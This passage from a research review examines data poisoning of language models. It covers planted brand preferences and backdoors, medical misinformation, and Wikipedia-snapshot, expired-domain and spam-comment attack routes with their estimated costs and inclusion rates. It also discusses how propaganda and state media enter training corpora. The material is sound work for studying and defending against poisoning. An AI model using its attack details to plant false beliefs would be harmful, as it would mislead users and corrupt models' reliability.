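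Before post-training, the clean 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 52.5%. Planted text raised the score by 11.2 points at the lowest rate, 18.7 at the middle rate and 19.0 at the highest. After post-training, the increases were only 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. These are hard to tell from noise, because they no longer rise steadily with the amount of poison and the scores of clean models of different sizes vary by about five points at this stage. But all 15 combinations of model size and poisoning rate still show a shift in the planted direction, which suggests that a little of the effect survives. This evidence is weaker than 15 independent tests would be, because the three rates at each size are compared with the same clean model.

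Smaller models kept a larger share of the planted preference. At the highest rate, the 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or 40%, while the largest kept 14%. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, was stronger in larger models. But a backdoor that makes an agent run a command is very different from a mild preference for Boeing, so neither result predicts what would happen to a propaganda claim in a much larger model.

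The planted texts in these runs labelled their speakers "User" and "Assistant", which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues therefore repeated the test at the highest rate without labels. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's score rose by 18.2 points before post-training, almost as much as with labels, but after post-training it was 0.3 points below the clean model's. In the 65-million-parameter model, the unlabelled text left an effect of 9.0 points, compared with 7.4 for the labelled text.

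Some of the drop may come from a change in test format. The team tested each model before post-training in the same format as the planted text, and afterwards in a chat format that the planted text had not used. Even the unlabelled texts were questions followed by answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about news articles or essays. The effect of planted articles would not necessarily survive post-training less well, since the backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived much better when documents stated it as fact than when they demonstrated it in sample dialogues.

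### How much text the shift took

The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, 0.001% of which is 520,000. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in every model size Souly and colleagues trained. But the planted question-and-answer texts were much shorter, averaging fewer than 40 words, so 520,000 tokens amount to roughly 10,000 of them. The team had only 40 different texts for each pair of rivals, so each one appeared about 250 times in the training data. Someone planting this much text in web comments would need thousands of successful comments, rather than 250 pages. The effect was also much weaker than the backdoor's, since the model favoured one company only somewhat more often, and post-training removed most of that effect.

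The same figures give a rough check on whether the amount of planted text or its share of the training data matters more. The table converts the poisoning rates into tokens and pairs models trained on similar amounts of planted text at rates ten times apart. The last two columns give the rise in the preference score, in percentage points.

| Planted tokens | Model size (parameters) | Poisoning rate | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
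|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 |

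The two models in each pair read about the same amount of planted text, and before post-training their shifts differ by less than two points in three of the four pairs. At a constant rate of 0.001%, the shift grows from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which read 20 times as much planted text. So the amount of planted text seems to predict a preference better than its share does, as it did with backdoors. But model size changes along with the rate in every pair. The shift also levels off at 18 to 20 points, so the agreement in the lower half of the table is weak evidence for this. After post-training, however, the smaller model in each pair shows the larger shift.

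These results don't establish a minimum number of documents, because a preference can shift gradually and the number needed depends on how large a shift someone wants. Even the smallest dose, about 26,000 tokens in the 65-million-parameter model, came with a rise of 3 points. The gibberish experiment, by contrast, had a fairly natural threshold because a model either wrote nonsense after the trigger or didn't.

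### Medical misinformation

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues planted false medical claims in The Pile, a public training corpus that includes medical literature. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 AI-written articles of vaccine misinformation, and the model's harmful content increased by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

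TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this poisoning rate, but that figure is hard to interpret without a clean model's error rate. TechSpot also reports more harmful content on medical subjects that the team hadn't targeted. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, note that Alber and colleagues used a blinded clinical review to judge the harm in generated passages. Such passages are closer to what a user would see than a comparison of two probabilities.

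This result shows that planted claims can have some effect even on a topic like vaccines, where the web contains a great deal of accurate text. The attack needed eight times as many documents as the backdoor, though, and the change was modest. The team also estimated that an attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100 to generate. This is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much training text, so the estimate is based on keeping the poisoned share the same. If the effect depends on the number of articles instead, 2,000 might be enough for the larger model too.

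### Competition from true text

How well true text competes with false text in training depends partly on how varied the falsehoods are. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data. If half the documents give the correct answer and the other half are spread evenly over N different errors, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.5 and each error gets 0.5/N. With five errors, the correct answer is five times as likely as any one of them. Ordinary mistakes tend to vary like this, but a campaign that repeats the same false claim would remove the correct answer's advantage.

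Real language models may favour the truth more than the proportion of true text in their training data implies. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The new training data consisted only of texts about 52 well-established facts, such as the fastest animal and the atomic number of gold. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the texts were false, 27–33% when half were, and more than 55% when at least 90% were. The figure for an even split may be this low because the original pretraining had already taught the models the correct answers.

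In a data void, nearly all the text on a subject may be false, which corresponds to the highest ratios in this experiment. But common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones, which goes against the idea that models' answers are easiest to change on obscure subjects. The experiment doesn't establish why, and even its specialised facts had an established correct answer, unlike the safety of an invented supplement.

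An experiment by Tian and Rizoiu gives the idea better support. They taught models false capital cities, then trained them further on either text that left out the affected countries or true statements about those countries. The text that left them out did not remove the false claims, and in one study answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. The true statements suppressed the false answers. If this holds for pretraining, a trillion tokens about other subjects would do little to correct a false claim, and nothing would correct it if there were no accurate text about its subject.

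Training a model to answer a direct question correctly again did not always restore its ability to use the fact in other questions. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed program picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. In one study, models were trained on false capitals in place of the true ones, then given extra training to correct them. They then preferred the true capital at least 96.4% of the time, but the program picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Models that had never read the false claims reached 88.4% after the same extra training. The wrong picks were mostly unrelated cities rather than the planted ones, so the earlier training had made the models' answers about the capitals unreliable without making them consistently favor the false claim.

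The game also shows that a high preference score doesn't always mean a large change in behaviour. Eight models trained on 1,000 false statements about each target country favoured the false capital in direct tests at least 95.8% of the time, yet the program picked that capital's card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthfully trained models. A low score can also mislead, because some models wrote the false claim in their own answers even though the true one scored higher in a direct comparison. The 2 or 3 points left after post-training in the Boeing experiment therefore don't show how often such a model would recommend Boeing to a user.

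### From 250 documents to 250 articles

The finding that 250 documents can change a model does not by itself show that 250 articles can make a model believe a false claim. That would also require the model to learn a claim about a real subject as easily as it learns an association with a meaningless trigger, and to keep the claim through post-training. This looks false for well-known companies, where a similar amount of planted text produced only a partial preference, most of which disappeared. It is more plausible for subjects on which almost no other text exists, but the experiments closest to this case use a different kind of training.

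Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a finished model with 70 billion parameters, on AI-written documents about a world in which a false claim was true. The documents imitated news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For each claim, the team mixed 40,000 documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one text. The models usually kept the planted beliefs even when told they had just learned something false, or when a second model pointed out the contradictions. Blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were easier to dislodge.

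One group of false claims resembled a data void because it concerned events after the model's training data ended. For example, nothing in that data could directly contradict the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. But the model often favored the false versions even before fine-tuning, because the team had chosen surprising real events and a story in which they never happened sounded more likely. These results are therefore of little use for estimating how many documents it takes to fill a gap in a model's knowledge.

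Tian and Rizoiu needed far fewer than 40,000 documents when they continued pretraining a small open model on real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people for various fire offences, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers put 100 short false passages, about 4,500 tokens in all, into 256,000 tokens of further training. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

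Over three runs, 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts included the claim that people had been arrested for arson. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to questions that didn't mention arson. The claim appeared in 3 of 36 answers from models trained on corrected versions of the posts, and in 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. In a single run with only 25 false passages, it appeared in 6 of 12 answers.

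The models often repeated the false story without the false number. Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the figure 183, and others put the number of arrests at 13 or 133. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers tested the number and the wording separately. The models repeated the arrest claim in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct figure of 24 but called the cases arrests for arson, and in none when the passages gave 183 but described the charges accurately. A developer who searched a model's answers for the false number would miss many of the false claims.

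These results show that a hundred short passages can plant a claim without a trigger, but the conditions favoured the planted text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, more than 1,000 times the lowest rate in the Boeing experiment, and they came at the end of training, with no post-training to weaken them. Someone who plants articles on the web can't arrange for a model to be trained on them at such a high concentration. The effect also varied between runs, from 2 to 8 of 12 answers.

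No published experiment appears to test directly whether a few hundred articles can plant a false claim in a model when accurate text on the subject is missing. Such a test would require pretraining models from scratch with, say, 100, 250 and 500 articles making a false claim about a subject that almost nothing else covers, repeating this with growing amounts of accurate text on the same subject, and testing the models after full post-training. The replay result gives some reason to expect that a few hundred articles could be enough. Graf and colleagues found weak effects in their larger models after post-training, which is a reason for doubt, though those models had plenty of other text about Boeing and Airbus to learn from.

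## Whether planted text survives crawling and filtering

These training experiments did not include the crawling, extraction and filtering that text planted on the web has to get through. The inclusion probability is the chance that text someone tries to place on a web page ends up in a training corpus.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers assumed an attacker could alter training data. To find out whether anyone could, they looked for cases where an attacker would know in advance what a dataset would contain.

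Developers often publish large image collections as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys one can serve new pictures to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten such collections and found that, in each, buying enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01% of the images cost less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that would be about 40,000 images.

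The team bought six expired domains from each collection, logged the requests, and returned only error messages. The requests included more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team also checked two of the collections and found no signs that someone had already tried such an attack.

This trick matters less for text. Common Crawl saves a page's content when its crawler visits, so a later owner of the domain can't change the saved copy. New pages on the site can still enter later crawls.

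Attackers could also exploit Wikipedia's snapshots. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes periodic snapshots, which many developers use for training. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever text an article contained when it was copied. In 2022, Wikipedia copied its English articles twice a month in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied.

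An edit must be made before Wikipedia takes its snapshot of the article, but late enough that it isn't reverted first. The team used 18 months of editing records to find the best timing. For each article, they took the probability that an edit would still be there at the snapshot, counted it as zero if the edit came too late, and averaged the results. With the best timing, 6.5% of articles would have carried the false text into the snapshot, which is more than 400,000 of the roughly 6.5 million articles English Wikipedia had at the time.

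The 6.5% is a share of articles, not of words or tokens. The team calculated it without editing Wikipedia. They chose cautious values for the timing but left out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its power to block users, which they expected would stop anyone from reaching that figure.

The effect on a whole training corpus depends on how much of it comes from Wikipedia. In a 2024 study of poisoned pretraining, Zhang and colleagues put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open model, so an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of the total. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open corpus, and altering 6.5% of those would affect about 0.004% of the corpus. The two shares may be measured differently, but either would be far more than a few hundred documents.

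### Changes since 2023

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the image collections, six of the ten collections gained cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that reveal any change to a file. Three collections released later had no hashes. Checking hashes also rejects files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million pictures in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly.

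The team also warned Wikipedia, whose snapshots have changed since. The Anome, a Wikipedia editor who runs a bot, wrote in the 2026 bug report *SQL metadata files problem* that Wikipedia now produces the snapshots on new infrastructure. According to a reply, two of the database files now appear once a month instead of twice. The download page of Wikimedia, the organisation that hosts Wikipedia, also gives a monthly schedule and directs users to a new kind of export. These changes may have nothing to do with the attack, but the 6.5% figure describes the 2022 procedure, and the new one would need its own measurement.

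An editor who follows Wikipedia's rules doesn't need to time an edit, because the text stays up. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on 118 of these passages and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, in five runs that each used a different order, and estimated how much each passage influenced the model's predictions. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the volunteers in every run. For other questions about the same companies and people, four to six did, about what chance would produce.

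The experiment is weak evidence about deployed chatbots, because half of the training data consisted of the edits and the team measured the model's predictions rather than its answers. The comparison passages were about other subjects, so anyone's writing on animal welfare might have had the same influence. Gnauck also belongs to the group whose work the study evaluates. But the edits are real and have lasted, and Wikipedia's defences against vandalism would not remove a slanted passage that cites its sources and breaks no rule.

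### The HalfLife estimate

Most training text comes from ordinary websites, where a person who plants text can't know which pages a developer will use. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for one way of reaching such sites, which is to post comments under other people's articles. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

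For the first term, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for comment systems and found them on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced real comments in saved pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and the extraction software used for Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of the planted comments. For the third, they ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters, and 5.5% passed. The table shows what happens to a million pages at each step.

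| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The product is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents. Getting that many into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts (250/0.0013) at 0.13%, or about 167,000 at 0.15%.

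An "attempt" here means trying a random page from the crawl, and 96.6% of those pages have no comments. The 190,000 attempts therefore place about 6,300 comments, which is a modest number for an automated spam campaign. Each placed comment has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of getting through extraction and filtering.

Graf and colleagues show that comments could affect more documents in Dolma 3 (0.13%) than Wikipedia contributes (0.067%). But this comparison counts a page with one 38-word comment the same as an entire encyclopaedia article.

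The same difference in length affects the target of 250. The backdoor documents were many times longer than these comments, so an attacker may need more than 250 comments, and propaganda would probably take even more. The smallest dose given to the largest model in the Boeing experiment was roughly 10,000 comments. Getting that many into a corpus would take more than 7 million attempts at HalfLife's rate, or about 250,000 comments on live pages.

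### Limits of the estimate

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming users or site owners. They posted comments on their own installation of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, and found that these reached the extracted text. But they had set it up to accept anonymous comments. A saved page doesn't show whether its owner blocks spam, reviews comments before they appear or deletes them later, so the share of pages open to planting is probably lower than 3.4%.

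Their own survey of comment systems supports this. Of 372,883 pages with such a system, only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents included would take more than 800,000 attempts. Spammers can create accounts, so the 0.03% figure is closer to a cautious estimate than to a limit.

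The sample also includes only pages that Common Crawl had already saved. To capture a planted comment, the crawler has to return to the page after the comment appears and before anyone removes it, and HalfLife has no separate term for this timing.

Dolma 3's filters are public, but the leading AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter or looser. Much of the loss at the filtering stage is also unrelated to the planted text. Dolma 3 keeps only English pages, so even a good article in Polish is removed along with its comments. Comments planted only under English articles would therefore have a better chance of surviving than the average suggests.

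The wording of a comment seems to matter less than the page it appears on. The filters score whole pages, so a comment benefits from appearing under a good article. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Pages with their original comments passed all the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise its planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed, but this didn't significantly improve survival.

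### Advertisements and empty pages

An advertiser can also put text on thousands of websites without owning them, and usually without asking each publisher. But Graf and colleagues found that this text doesn't reach the corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. Web pages typically load advertisements by running a script in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

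Some crawlers do run the scripts that load advertisements, so the team revisited 10,000 of the pages with an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but three quarters of them held their advertisement in a separate frame that extraction software can't read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. Two thirds of that text was suggested topics that Google shows when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was stray computer code.

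Crawlers have missed some propaganda articles in the same way. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through sites posing as independent news outlets. DFRLab found many of the sites in the archive, but their articles appeared only after a script ran, so the archived pages it checked contained no article text.

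### Rewriting and false claims

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had already passed the filters and added the four types of poison from Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages tested | What had to survive | Survival rate |
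|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 257 | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 310 | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than a rival | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

A backdoor depends on an exact string of characters, the trigger, which a model that tidies up prose removes because it looks like a mistake. The harmful answers remained in 70% of the pages, but they can't create the backdoor without the trigger. A propaganda claim depends on its meaning, which a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve. Rewriting therefore happens to be a fairly strong defence against the backdoors in these experiments, but a weak one against false statements about a war or a vaccine.

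Rewriting might even help the false statement, because it turns a rough comment into a sentence in the tone of an encyclopaedia. Only about half of the surviving claims kept their question-and-answer form. Plain prose also lasted better in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment. But nobody appears to have tested this by training a model on rewritten propaganda, and Graf and colleagues tried only one rewriting model and one instruction.

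Filters have a similar weakness, because they measure whether a document looks like good writing or working code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a protest service that website owners can use to feed AI crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Three annotators examined 164 of the code samples and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5%. Even so, 93.6% of the service's code passed the public filters designed for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

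The same team found 564 documents in Common Crawl that came from the public addresses of three such tools. The documents included output from Poison Fountain and from "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. One of them, a page of deliberate nonsense from a tarpit called Nepenthes, was also in FineWeb, a released, filtered dataset that many developers use for pretraining. One in 564 can't be treated as a survival rate, because crawlers saved some of these pages in 2026 and a dataset contains only pages from the crawls its developers used.

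### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

A campaign that publishes on its own websites needs crawlers to collect its pages. According to a Mozilla Foundation study of Common Crawl, the archive favours domains that many other sites link to. It also deliberately filters very little. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, identified pages on 919 sites that linked to the Pravda network's articles between July 2024 and July 2025. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, DFRLab counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

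Over the same period, the number of articles Common Crawl held from the network's English-language site grew from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*. DFRLab thinks the crawler had come to rate the domain more highly, and also points to the site's directory of pages, which makes its articles easy for a crawler to find. Both explanations are plausible, but the audit tested neither. A monthly crawl contains around 2 billion pages, so even if one crawl held all 40,000 articles, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

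A page in Common Crawl can still be filtered out before a model is trained on it. DFRLab looked for traces in a finished model by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checking whether the model continued with the original text. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda network this way, because the model's training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

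Older material gave mixed results. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site in the Russian Doppelgänger campaign, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the site's articles.

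DFRLab correctly concludes that archiving a page doesn't guarantee that a model learns from it, but this test can't show that Meta's filters removed the Doppelgänger site. Models repeat only a small part of their training text word for word, mostly passages that occur many times, and an article can affect a model's answers even if the model can't repeat it. The RT result is stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long article by chance, although it could have learned the text from copies on other websites. That result supports DFRLab's broader claim that propaganda has already entered training data, but it provides no evidence that the Pravda network's pages have.

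Brandizzi, a researcher who has worked on training language models, reports much larger numbers in the blog post *The Digital Poisoners*. Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains and found 1.97 million matching documents from 2024 alone. The same domains accounted for 28,918 documents in Nemotron, a filtered corpus from the chip company Nvidia. The part Nvidia rates as high quality had 30 matches per million documents, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part.

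These figures probably include a lot of ordinary journalism. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and established newspapers such as Ukrainska Pravda and Slovakia's Pravda use the name. Ukrainian and Slovak account for two thirds of the documents. Brandizzi's counts also begin in 2013 and include 880,000 documents from 2020, but the network's English site only began growing in 2023. Real newspapers would also explain why the matches are concentrated in the high-quality part of Nemotron. Brandizzi classified only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda and did not analyse English.

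No one seems to have reliably counted Pravda-network pages in a filtered open corpus, although researchers have counted Chinese state text in the multilingual corpus CulturaX. Few developers appear to have looked for the network's pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers removed the network's domains, along with others under EU sanctions. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda.

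### Smaller languages

HalfLife can't estimate inclusion probability for languages other than English, because Dolma 3's filters keep only English. Graf and colleagues still expect smaller languages to be more exposed, since a campaign can more easily fill a large part of the web in a language with few pages. But if the number of planted documents matters more than their share, as the training experiments suggest, a smaller corpus doesn't by itself reduce the number an attacker needs. It does contain fewer accurate documents to compete with a false claim, and on many subjects it may contain none.

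Wikipedia's snapshots had a related weakness in 2022. Carlini and colleagues repeated their calculation for 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to alter than the English one. The median share of articles an attacker could have altered was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which made the timing of each snapshot easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because they have less other good text.

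Developers often repeat text in smaller languages during training. The TildeOpen team did this to balance those languages against English, showing the model each document up to 2.5 times on average. Any planted page that got through the filters could be repeated too. The Pravda network already publishes for very small audiences. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) lists Māori speakers in New Zealand and readers in Ossetia and Abkhazia among the network's targets.

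## State-controlled media in training data

A government that controls the press can get text into a training corpus without spam comments or sham news sites, because its newspapers publish large amounts of text that anyone can read for free. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six linked studies to follow such text from the Chinese government's scripts to the answers of commercial chatbots. They looked for the text in training data in the first two studies, trained a model on it in the third, and compared chatbots' answers in different languages in the other three.

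The team studied "state-coordinated media", meaning news text that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. China suited the project because the researchers could trace many of the scripts. Chinese also uses different tokens from English, so they expected a model's answers in Chinese to depend more on Chinese training text.

### Scripted news in an open corpus

The search began with two collections. The first held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had traced to scripts from the central government. Both party and commercial newspapers had printed these articles. The second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

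The team compared both collections with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. They scored each pair of documents by the five-word sequences the two share. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times sequence i occurs in each document, the score is Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²), which is 0 when the documents share no sequences and 1 when the counts are identical. The team counted scores of at least 0.2 as matches. Two assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches, those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, and found signs of copying in 86% and 95% of them.

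About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues found that documents matching state text outnumber those matching Chinese Wikipedia's text by 12 to 1 in CulturaX. They also report a ratio of about 41 to 1, but for that figure they identified Wikipedia pages by web address. The 12 to 1 ratio is the fairer comparison because CulturaX's developers had removed duplicates, so some Wikipedia text may survive only as copies on other sites.

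Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked every known state outlet would keep most of this text. The ten web domains with the most matches include those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched by web address and found that state outlets supply 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another open corpus. The two results are compatible, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, although the teams used different corpora and lists of sites.

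A page can match a state text without supporting the government, for example by quoting a long official statement in order to criticize it. Most matched documents share only some passages with a state text, and many are web pages that mix several kinds of content. Waight and colleagues think official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet probably account for more matches than reprinted articles do. But the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state publishes. Match rates were higher when the team searched for articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of the evening television news.

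### Phrases that chatbots complete from memory

In the second study, the team looked for traces of the text in finished commercial models. They selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated text and 1,000 characteristic of other Chinese web pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the real one was less than 40% of the longer continuation's length.

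The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general ones. Official language is formulaic, though, and a model might guess how a stock phrase ends without having read it. To check, the team measured how much the continuations of each opening varied in a sample of CulturaX, using the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of cases with continuation i. Entropy is zero if an opening always continues the same way. The median was 0.836 for state phrases and 0.002 for general ones, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess.

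That makes lucky guessing unlikely, but the models could still have learned the phrases from the many unofficial pages that repeat them. The team also got models to reproduce some three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, which is better evidence that whole articles were in the training data. Neither test shows that the articles changed the models' answers to political questions.

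### Extra training on scripted news

To test that, one would ideally train two large models from scratch, identical except that one never read any state-coordinated text. Waight and colleagues couldn't afford this, so they gave extra pretraining to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had very little Chinese in its original training data. They trained three versions, each on 64,000 examples from a different source:

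- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, without any that resembled state-coordinated text.

The team then post-trained every version on the same set of about 6,700 mostly English instructions. They asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. If the retraining had no effect, each model's answer would be chosen about half the time. The model retrained on 6,400 examples of scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

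This figure would be hard to interpret without the other two sets. Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that almost any Chinese text might have changed its answers, and the general web pages are used to measure that effect. The other newspaper articles are used to measure the effect of ordinary reporting on similar subjects. All three sets made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect.

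The Chinese state also controls the newspapers in the second set, so the gap between the two kinds of news reflects only the effect of scripting and probably understates the overall effect of state control. Part of the gap could also come from subject matter, because the topic categories were as broad as "local politics" and scripted articles might cover more flattering subjects within them.

When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web pages both answered yes. After training on 64,000 examples of unscripted news, the model answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country and cited "people's democracy", a party concept. Other answers fit this pattern less well. On whether local elections are fair, the original model was already fairly positive, and the version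 trained on general web pages wrongly described China as having a multi-party system.

Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, gave similar results. But the experiment favoured the scripted text, because the model was trained on it last, in high concentration, and with little post-training afterwards. When the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect weakened. Planted brand preferences also faded in post-training, so the effect could be much smaller in a commercial model, which gets far more post-training.

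The effect was also strongest in simplified Chinese, the language of the scripted articles. When the researchers asked the same questions in other languages, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and somewhat smaller in Korean. These three languages share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers changed too, but less. The researchers could therefore test commercial models whose training they couldn't control by comparing answers across languages. If state text had influenced these models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

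### The same question in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 questions such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader and whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp", once in each language. They translated the answers so that nine assistants could read both in the same language without knowing which was the original. The assistants then chose the answer that was more favourable to the subject. On 70 questions about China, they chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

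That second average includes some questions on which the evaluators leaned towards the Chinese answer and others on which they leaned towards the English one. The direction probably depends on which country the question is about. In a larger test, in which language models judged answers to 828 questions about six countries, several of the tested models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

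For China, the judges found the Chinese answer more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons with Claude Sonnet, 88.2% with the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% with GPT-3.5 and 84.0% with GPT-4o. A correction based on a sample of human judgements changed the results very little.

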